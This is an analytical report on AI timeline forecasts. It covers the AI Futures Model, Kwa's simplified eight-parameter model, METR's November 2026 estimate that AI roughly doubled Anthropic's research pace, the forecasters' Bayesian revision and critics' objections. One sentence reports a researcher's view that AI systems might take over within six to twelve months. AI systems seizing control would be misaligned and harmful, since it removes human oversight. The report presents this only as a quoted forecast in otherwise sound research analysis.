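The choice of inputs is a bigger problem. Every anchor includes at least one number that the forecaster had to guess, and each forecaster already had a date in mind. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had stayed between 2027 and 2030 since November 2020, before any of these three measures existed in a usable form. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that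 confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his own uplift parameters.

Comparing forecasters is a better test than comparing one forecaster's anchors. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same three methods and much of the same evidence, but their medians for AC were more than two years apart. The date depended more on who supplied the inputs than on which anchor they used. Agreement among the anchors also didn't protect against a shared error. Lifland and colleagues revised the forecast again in November, after METR's estimate of AI's effect on research turned out much higher than even Kokotajlo's version had predicted.

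### From the model's output to a forecast

The three forecasters adjust the model's output in different ways.

In December 2025, Lifland put his median for AC later than the model's. He put his median for TED-AI, which matches top human experts at nearly all mental work, at the start of 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip factories and the wider economy, all of which could speed up the later stages. His adjustments cut the gap between the AC and TED-AI medians from about five and a half years to two and a half.

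Kokotajlo kept the model's median in December but widened the range on both sides. Intuitively, he expected AC in less than five years, with events resembling the AI 2027 scenario a year or two late. He mostly deferred to the model where it gave later dates. In August he again accepted its result, but moved his AC forecast one month earlier because the grading of AI 2027 pointed to mid-2027.

Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the chance of AC it gave him from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. For the time from AC to TED-AI, he adjusted the simulation runs. He gave each run a randomly chosen maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to represent faster chip production. In a quarter of the runs he also set a minimum of six months, in case research includes delays that the equations leave out.

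These adjustments can account for things a formula misses, but they make the forecast harder to trace. A critic can change β on the website and see how the date changes, but can't do the same with Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes. Publishing the model's output and the adjusted forecast separately at least shows how much the adjustments change the date.

In August 2026, the group began to assume no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for one, but the forecasters had given this little thought, and some had assumed there would be none. Comparisons with earlier medians are therefore slightly unreliable, because part of any change may come from the new assumption.

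## A model with eight parameters in place of thirty-three

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a much smaller version of the AI Futures Model. He built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours. Changing one guess about how time horizons grow could move the larger model's forecast from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to tell which guess was right. So he left them out, along with most of the larger model's other parts, and checked whether the forecast changed much.

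His model forecasts when AI will do 99% of the work of AI research and development. It has two equations. In one, labour and computing power produce research, which improves software:

**S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)**

The other gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

**f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × ln(C × S ÷ E)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency; S′ is its increase per year | Growing 5x a year in January 2026 |
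| L | Human researchers | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x in 2030, slowing to 1.25x by 2058 |
| f | Share of research tasks AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| α and ζ | Returns to labour and to computing power | Together 0.8 to 1, with α making up 12% to 35% of the total |
| β | How quickly research gets harder as software improves | 0.3 to 1 |
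| v | How quickly more effective compute becomes more automation | 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from the starting value of f |

Kwa described the values as educated guesses, which he took from other timelines models and from asking around.

### From automated tasks to faster research

As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks AI can't do, which here makes labour worth 1/(1 − f) times as much. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. The next table also shows the effect on the pace of research when α is 0.21, the middle of its range.

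| Share of tasks AI can do | Labour multiplied by | Pace of research multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.6 |

Even a hundredfold gain in labour does not triple the pace of research, because crowding and scarce computers hold it back here too.

Meanwhile research gets harder. With β at 0.65, once software is ten times better, the next 1% improvement takes 4.5 times as much research.

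The curve for f is S-shaped. METR's note illustrates v with the rise from 50% to 73% automation, which takes a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute at the fast end of the range and a 67-fold increase at the slow end. Near the top of the curve, each further increase in effective compute by the same factor automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. At the middle of the range, effective compute must grow about 700-fold to cut the remaining human work to a tenth.

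### Three cautious assumptions and one that isn't

Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that delay the date:

- Capability never grows superexponentially unless its inputs do. The larger model lets time horizons do so.
- AI never does all the work. In the larger model, the curve for coding is heading for 105% by default, so it passes 100% at some finite level of effective compute. Kwa's only approaches 100%.
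- Extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. With 90% of tasks automated, labour therefore rises only tenfold, against 32-fold for coding in the larger model.

His treatment of labour and computing power makes the predicted date earlier. He used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Doubling the computing power always speeds up research by the same percentage, however few researchers there are. In the larger model, a shortage of either input slightly limits the gains from adding more of the other.

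When Kwa asked Lifland why he hadn't used the simpler formula, Lifland answered that it implausibly allows unlimited progress from a fixed staff with unlimited computing power. Kwa found this less implausible. He guessed that a company with unlimited computing power could build superintelligence within weeks, and that the superintelligence could then make discoveries that would take people billions of years. He also argued that the ratio of labour to computing changes too little before 2035 for the choice of formula to matter. One of the larger model's builders accepted this argument for Kwa's model, but only because that model rules out complete automation.

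### What moves the date

The note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 in its discussion. In most runs, by 2035 software is at least a thousand times more efficient than in 2026, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher.

Solving the equations with every parameter at the midpoint of its range gives a similar date, early 2033. Effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold to take AI from 37.5% of the tasks to 99%. At the starting pace of 13x a year, that would take until autumn 2031. The model's date is later because research gets harder and because staff and computing grow more slowly after 2029.

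The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their midpoints.

| Input | Favourable end of range | Unfavourable end of range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of automation (1/v of 1.5 or 4.2) | end of 2028 | early 2038 |
| Difficulty of research (β of 0.3 or 1) | early 2030 | mid-2035 |
| Present automation (f of 0.5 or 0.25) | early 2032 | early 2034 |
| Labour's share of returns (35% or 12%) | early 2033 | early 2033 |

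In METR's own sensitivity analysis, too, v and β matter most and everything else has a modest effect. So the least certain number is again one that links two quantities, in this case how much automation increases with a given gain in effective compute. David Rein, a colleague of Kwa's, thought 1/v was at least 2.1. Using his range pushes the midpoint date back by about a year.

Raising labour's share of the returns from 12% to 35% shifts the forecast by two or three months, even though AI speeds up research only by adding labour. The effect is small because labour and computing power both grow enormously. By the time AI does 99% of the work in the midpoint run, labour has grown to about 740 times its January 2026 level and computing power to 280 times. Research output rises about 180-fold if labour's share is 12% and about 220-fold if it is 35%.

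AI's help with research also has surprisingly little effect on the date. If the boost to labour stays at its January 2026 level permanently, the midpoint run reaches 99% only about nine months later than it otherwise would. Most of the progress comes from computing power and human research, as it did when Crox re-ran the Full Takeoff Model.

### "Any reasonable timelines model"

After trying several variations, Kwa concluded that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Progress would hit a wall, in his sense, if growth in computing and staff slowed around 2030, nobody found a better design, and AI companies found nothing new worth spending their resources on.

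His equations don't quite support this. A Superhuman AI Researcher can run AI research without people, but in his model people always have some work left to do. Using 99% as a stand-in for the milestone greatly affects the forecast date. In the midpoint run, AI does 90% of the work by early 2029, 99% by early 2033 and 99.9% only in mid-2037. Someone who thinks the last 1% includes the judgement that makes a great researcher could accept every number in the model and still expect the milestone after 2036.

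The claim also fails inside the model's own ranges. Kwa noted that slow automation delays the median to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, but his range goes up to 4.2. With v and β both set to their slowest values, the date is about 2042. If computing power grows only 1.25x a year from 2030, a much milder slowdown than his wall, the midpoint date also moves to 2036, even though software keeps improving. The model doesn't otherwise reach that growth rate until 2058.

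Economists have built models with much longer delays. In a February talk summarised by Princeton (2026), Jones and Tonetti treated the economy as a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they take over, but the tasks left to people slow overall growth, so AI may bring explosive growth only after a 75-year delay. That forecast covers the whole economy, and AI research may be far easier to automate than nursing or construction. One reader of Kwa's note added tighter bottlenecks to Kwa's model and was surprised that they delayed the date by only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth in computing mattered much more.

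Kwa's claim, then, is reasonable as a statement about medians for anyone who expects computing to keep growing and the automation curve to hold, but it is too strong as a statement about all reasonable models. One of the larger model's builders thought the simple model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model implied, and said he might need other simple models for cases where AI arrives late.

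### What the agreement is worth

METR's note concludes that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". The small model shows that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential time horizons, complete automation or a separate account of research taste. Those were among the most disputed parts of the larger model.

The agreement between the two models' dates is weak evidence that the date is right. Kwa chose his path for computing power after 2030 to approximate the larger model's. Both models use the same law of software progress and an S-shaped automation curve, and many of the guesses come from the same small group of forecasters. If that group is wrong about future chip supplies, both models are wrong in the same direction. The dates are also close partly because some of Kwa's changes make the date earlier and others make it later.

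The spread of dates is probably too narrow, because Kwa gave ranges for only five of the eight parameters. The other three (growth in staff, growth in computing and the present pace of software progress) each have a single value, so no run includes a shortage of chips or investors losing interest. Cotra's fixed growth rates made early dates look too unlikely, and the fixed rates here could make late dates look too unlikely.

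For each of the five ranges, he drew independently from a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line to a peak and falls in a straight line to zero. If the peak is in the middle, a draw falls in the slowest third of its range 22% of the time. Two independent draws both fall there only 5% of the time, or in about two of the forty runs on his graphs. If v and β always moved together, both would fall there in about nine runs. They might well be linked, since a kind of research that AI handles badly could make further software gains harder to find and also leave more work for people. Other links could make the true spread narrower, and the model can't represent either kind of link.

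Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

### Detail against robustness

Kwa admired the larger model's attempt to represent AI development in detail, and accepted that some of that detail was needed because the world is complicated. A more complex model can be more accurate, but it can also depend more on its assumptions, fit past data too closely, and be harder to understand. When the larger model came out, he had complained that it had so many parameters that he had to trust whoever had estimated them. He needed an hour with its builders before he felt he understood it.

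The builders replied that a few parameters matter far more than the rest. Their website has main sliders for the five most influential ones, and users can switch some features off. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defends the detail by arguing that a forecaster has to weigh many considerations anyway, and a model makes this weighing explicit. Leaving a consideration out amounts to assuming that it has no effect. Kokotajlo added that a forecaster should turn to a model this detailed only after deciding on simpler grounds that human-level AI is possible and might come soon.

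Kwa's model can't forecast how quickly superintelligence would follow automation, because that depends on research taste, which he left out. For the date of automation alone, the small model has the practical advantage that a critic can check every assumption in an afternoon.

A small model can also look more certain than it should. One commenter objected that Kwa treated the swing from 2028 to 2049 as a defect, when it might accurately reflect how little anyone knows. Kwa answered that much of the uncertainty came from using time horizons to predict automation, and that forecasters could avoid it by measuring uplift directly. He didn't think a modeller should widen the ranges just to match a less certain overall view.

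This works only if uplift is easier to estimate, which one of the larger model's builders doubted. Kwa's example in that exchange shows the difficulty. He supposed that AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. He derived the second figure from the 1.6x uplift given on the larger model's website. If the share kept rising at that pace along the S-shaped curve, it would reach 99% in late 2031. But the website was out of date, and the correct estimate was 1.8x. That small correction moves the date to early 2030.

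Better measurements are now available, but they are still hard to interpret. In July, Kwa (2026) used a report from Anthropic that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of a researcher's job and the rest was no faster, researchers' output would have risen by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8x. He lowered this to about 2.5x to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. His colleague Nate Rush thought the true increase in code might be only about 2.5x, after discounting for wordier code and code of little value. Under the same formula, researchers' output would have risen only 1.6x.

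In the February model, an uplift of 2.5x means AI can do 60% of the tasks, a level the midpoint run doesn't reach until early 2027. An uplift of 1.6x means AI can do 37%, almost exactly the share at which that run started. If anything, both percentages are too low, because Kwa was estimating how much faster each researcher works, which helps more than the same increase in the number of researchers.

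In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence on the pace of progress, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI, and saw no strong diminishing returns. These findings favour a low β. In the midpoint run, by contrast, software progress slows slightly during 2026, and even with β at 0.3 its pace doesn't double until about 2029.

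## What happened when new data contradicted a model: the November 2026 revision

METR's November assessment also contradicted the AI Futures Model, which its builders had revised less than three months earlier. In August they had written that better methods and evidence made them somewhat more confident in their dates. They published new dates five days after METR's assessment.

### What METR found at Anthropic

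A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

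The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave from 1.1x to 2.9x, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4x. METR said the 1.4x figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule this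 out, because their scores continue the faster rise.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

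Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what was removed. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. She now works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the full version. Critics can therefore dispute the AECI estimate but have to trust the 80% figure, and the AI Futures Model needs both numbers.

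In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### Why a 1.7x speed-up was a surprise

Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). In August, even in the most aggressive of their distributions, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

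In the AI 2027 scenario, AI does not speed up progress by 1.7x until about April 2027, so on this measure events were five months ahead of the scenario. As recently as July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated, from a much broader set of predictions, that progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

The 1.7x speed-up applies to all progress, including the part that comes from buying more chips. Cotra explains in three steps why researchers' own work must be speeding up much more than overall progress. She starts from a doubling of overall progress.

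- Capability depends on training compute and software. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2x to 3x because METR's estimates are uncertain.
- Better software comes from researchers' work and from computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work faster by the square of that figure, or 4x to 9x.
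- Improvements get harder to find. After several months of faster progress, researchers need even more help to keep up the pace, so Cotra's final guess is about 10x.

She means that each researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast, which would help far more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about 12x in informal polls, and she was struck by how closely the two figures matched.

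Under the calculation in Cotra's first step, software must improve 2 to 2.4 times as fast for AI to produce a 1.7x speed-up. In the median case of the AI Futures Model, an AI that could replace every programmer speeds up research only 1.8x through coding, so either Anthropic's AI was already helping to choose experiments as well, or the model's estimate of the speed-up from coding is too low. Kwa's February model has the same problem. With returns to labour at the middle of their range, AI would have to do 97% or 98% of research tasks to produce such a speed-up, and his midpoint run doesn't reach that share until after 2029. In both models, a shortage of computers for experiments greatly limits research, however much labour AI provides.

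The contradiction is much weaker at the low end of METR's estimates. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, as the data from all developers suggest, and AI caused 80% of the speed-up, AI's contribution would be 1.3x. If overall progress were 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution would be 1.2x. Both are about what Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who was less surprised than most. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

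### Discarding the runs that do not fit

Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter distributions but discarded the simulated runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match 1.7x. They calculated the dates from the remaining runs. If the model produces 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 400 reach 1.7x by November.

This is a simple form of Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

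**P(run given observation) = P(observation given run) × P(run) ÷ P(observation)**

Every run starts with the same probability. The filter sets P(observation given run) to 1 for runs that match the observation and 0 for all others, so the matching runs share all the probability equally. No one has to adjust a parameter by hand, but the matching runs contain an unusual selection of parameter values, mostly ones that let AI speed up research early.

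Among the surviving runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is February 2027. In the median case, AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) had already reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. Because this second estimate is about the present, Anthropic's researchers could check it against their own experience.

The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI's contribution in May 2026 had been 1.2x, and the dates moved later. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months meant the gain above 1x grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. Most runs that satisfied the November condition were accelerating even faster. The second condition removed many of those runs, and the slower ones that remained took longer to reach SAR.

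Filtering gives the right answer if the model's equations are right and METR's figure is accurate. But an observation this unlikely under a model is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% sure of the equations, and thought a speed-up of 1.7x had a 4% chance if they were right and a 30% chance if they were wrong. After observing 1.7x, the forecaster should be only about 35% sure of them. The 80% and 30% are invented, but the filter would give the same February date whatever they were, because it assumes the equations are right.

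The filter also treats METR's estimate as more precise than METR does. A less strict method would weight each run by how likely METR's result would be if that run were true. Runs with a speed-up of 1.3x or 1.4x would then keep some weight. There were many more of them to begin with, so they could make the median much later.

The surviving runs can also produce the speed-up only through mechanisms in the model. If Anthropic had moved a large share of its chips from other uses to experiments, for instance, progress would speed up once and the effect would then fade. In the filtered runs, however, AI causes the whole 1.7x speed-up, and better AI makes research faster still. A cause missing from the model could equally make the true date earlier, so this is a reason to widen the range more than to move the date later.

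Lifland and colleagues knew that something had gone wrong and looked for the cause in both the parameters and the equations. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidate explanations was that, in the median case, AI close to the Automated Coder threshold speeds up coding too little to match METR's estimate.

### Simpler extrapolations and the new forecasts

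Because the model had failed, the forecasters also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The equations are right and AI's contribution is 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Each point adds more uplift than the last, and this effect keeps growing in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
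| Automation of tasks at Anthropic | The company's own figures for how much of its research AI can do continue on trend | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff reports of uplift | Reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method gives July or September depending on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The method based on uplift per point gives December if staff reports are accurate, and July if the whole speed-up from AI has come in the past year.

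Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are not independent. The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the forecasters used the filtered runs to judge which parameter values were plausible for the simplified version. Several of the other methods rely on statements by Anthropic or its staff about their own work. Davidson's model forecasts superintelligence in about a year, but only if its assumption about software holds. The latest date comes from extrapolating the staff reports directly. Lifland and colleagues suspected that assuming an exponential trend was too cautious for this method, but also that the staff were too optimistic.

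The table does at least show that the 2027 forecast does not depend on the filter. The research taste method predicts SAR in 2027 even if progress never speeds up again, provided the recent pace is real and research taste keeps rising with it.

All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that TED-AI, which matches top human experts at nearly all mental work, would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They also warned that the modelling might contain errors and called for companies to pause or slow development.

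Others also moved their dates earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the AI Futures Project had moved in the right direction but worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought the project should have made a large part of this change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

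### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, first published an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. On 22 November he explained why he had become less comfortable with that position. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) begins with what METR measured, progress toward automating AI research. People who expect human-level AI to take much longer often accept that AI research may soon be automated. They doubt that an automated researcher could quickly master everything else, because in some fields the data it would need are slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that point.

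This is a strong objection to the forecast for TED-AI but hardly affects the one for SAR. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly because a company can use an SAR to build better AI. That doesn't answer Tadepalli, who says this link is in dispute. The forecasters did allow for some delay, since they gave TED-AI a lower chance than SAR of arriving in 2027.

Tadepalli also objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not more compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute, so he thinks Anthropic probably did. Using a model by Greenblatt, he calculates that doubling experiment compute from its trend level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. He expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

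His figure suggests that this would take more than a doubling of experiment compute. If overall progress has doubled and experiment compute accounts for 1.24x of it, 1.6x is left for everything else, which is close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. To matter equally, the two causes would each have to contribute about 1.4x. Experiment compute would then have to be about three times its trend level, if its effect stays as strong at higher levels. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether it was that high.

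The cause matters for the forecast because AI's help can keep growing as AI improves, while a company can shift chips toward experiments only until it runs short of them for other uses.

### Could researchers really be seven times faster?

Tadepalli's earlier explainer had found that AI would have to make researchers seven times faster to speed up overall progress by about 1.6x. Ryan Greenblatt had defined a 4x speed-up of staff, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, as one where a company would be equally happy with its present AI or with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4x, and wrote that he would greatly shorten his timelines if he came to believe it had.

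Tadepalli now thinks a 7x speed-up is implausible because of the trade-offs it implies. His figures follow the rule that making every researcher n times faster is worth as much as having n² times as many researchers. A 7x speed-up is then worth having 49 times as many researchers, so a company with that speed-up should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. It should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute. By the same rule, the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported would be worth more than 99% of the researchers. Tadepalli suspects that the staff would reject such trades.

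OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Giving up 40% of headcount implies that the newer AI provides a speed-up of 1 ÷ √0.6, or about 1.3x, and the answer about computing power gives nearly the same result. In Greenblatt's model, a 1.3x speed-up makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

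The two surveys are less contradictory than they look, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and OpenAI's question covers only the improvement since then. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.3 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total speedup would be about 1.7x, still far below 7x. The squaring rule may also break down at such extremes, since the remaining 2% of a research staff could not cover all its specialities however fast they worked. The absurdity of losing 98% of the staff is therefore partly evidence against the rule, not only against the 7x figure.

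Still, there are good reasons to distrust the 12x figure. It comes from informal Slack polls that Anthropic's staff answered by choosing emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Tadepalli wrote his own review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. He could easily have reported a 5x speed-up, but that was one burst of work, not his usual job. People may also choose large numbers when asked for multiples. Someone who says they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

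An earlier survey by METR (2026) found a similar problem. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4x to 2x. Other evidence suggests the true figure is above 1.3x. Kwa's July estimate for Anthropic was about 2.5x, and even his colleague Nate Rush's more sceptical reading of the same code figures implies 1.6x. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be slightly above 1.3x.

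If AI contributes 1.12x and experiment compute contributes 1.24x, the two together make progress about 1.4 times as fast. This is also METR's estimate when it includes all developers' models. Someone who accepts both of Tadepalli's figures therefore has to believe either that the 2x estimate is too high or that a third cause contributes.

METR has since tried a better way to measure uplift than asking people about it. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

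Like the OpenAI survey, the pilot compares a newer AI with an older one, and its result is well above 1.3x. But it covers a single task in which progress is easy to measure, and AI tends to do best on such tasks. Research also includes deciding what to work on, which the participants didn't have to do.

### Evidence from other companies

Tadepalli also thinks Google DeepMind's recovery counts against the new forecasts. If AI's help with research were now decisive, the companies with the best internal AI should be extending their lead. He had stopped considering DeepMind a contender, but its Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks, although its research automation results looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. Following a leader can also be easier than leading, so the recovery is only modest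 evidence about how fast the leader is progressing. He suspects forecasters react more strongly to evidence for acceleration than to evidence against it.

Test results still point toward rapid progress. On 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence from publicly available models and warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

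*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the lengths of the tasks that AI completes in actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

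A constant gap of 33x would mainly delay the forecasts by twenty months, the time five doublings take if horizons double every four months. But Naam found that the gap was widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than either the benchmark trend or the scenario predicted. If that continues, benchmark progress will become a steadily worse guide to how much research AI can do. The public evidence for METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace also comes from benchmarks.

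## Which inputs move the date most

METR's November report concerned a single input, how much AI speeds up research, yet forecasters moved their dates by a year or more. Other inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten with much less effect. Most of the difference follows from the one-line formula. If G is the gap in orders of magnitude and r is yearly growth, also in orders of magnitude, then:

**T = G ÷ r**

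If the gap G is one order of magnitude larger, T rises by 1/r years. If the growth rate r is higher by a small amount δ, T falls by G/r − G/(r + δ) = Gδ/(r(r + δ)) years, or about Gδ/r² years.

In the earlier example, with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and growth of 3.6x a year, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by 1.8 years. The slope for growth is 39 years per unit, but a whole unit would mean growth of 36x a year instead of 3.6x. An increase of a tenth of a unit, from 3.6x to 4.5x, makes the date 3.3 years earlier.

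The slope is reliable only for small changes. For growth of 10.7x a year, it predicts a date 18 years earlier, but the exact formula gives a date 10 years earlier. The slope overestimates the shift because each further increase in growth moves the date less than the one before.

The same percentage change in the gap or in growth has almost the same effect on the wait. A gap 10% larger makes the wait 10% longer, and growth 10% slower makes it 11% longer. Growth caused more of the error in past forecasts because its estimates were off by a larger percentage. A tenfold error in the threshold changes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude by only 8%, whereas going from 3.6x to 10.7x growth raises r by 85%.

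An input's effect on the forecast is its slope (how far the date moves per unit change in the input) multiplied by its uncertainty. At growth of 3.6x a year, an uncertainty of three orders of magnitude either way in the threshold makes the date uncertain by more than five years in each direction. Critics of the biological anchors therefore had reason to dispute the threshold, even though each order of magnitude moves the date little.

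### Changing one input at a time

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, which modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain a prediction is, while sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause that uncertainty. A Monte Carlo simulation that produces a range of dates does only the first.

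Modellers usually measure how much each input moves the date with one-at-a-time analysis. They set every input to its best guess, move one input to the low and high ends of its range, record the change in the date, and return that input to its best guess before moving the next. The method is popular because any change in the date must come from the input that moved.

Varying one input at a time never tests unusual values of two inputs together. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* proves geometrically how few of the possible combinations this covers. If each input's range is one edge of a box, the tested points all lie on lines through the centre, inside a ball that just touches the sides. The ball fills about half the box with three inputs, but only a quarter of one percent with ten. With the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model, it fills far less than a trillionth.

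These figures measure the volume of the box, but they are a poor guide to how much the date changes in its corners. If the inputs' effects add up, one-at-a-time analysis misses nothing, and Saltelli and colleagues accept it for models proved to be linear. Timeline models are not linear, since even the smallest divides one input by another.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs at once and then works out how much of the spread each one causes. Its results are often called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a single input, the calculation goes like this:

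- Fix the input at one value and average the dates over all values of the others.
- Repeat this for every value the input could take.
- Calculate the variance of these averages and divide it by the variance of all the dates.

The result, called the first-order index, is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone discovered the input's true value.

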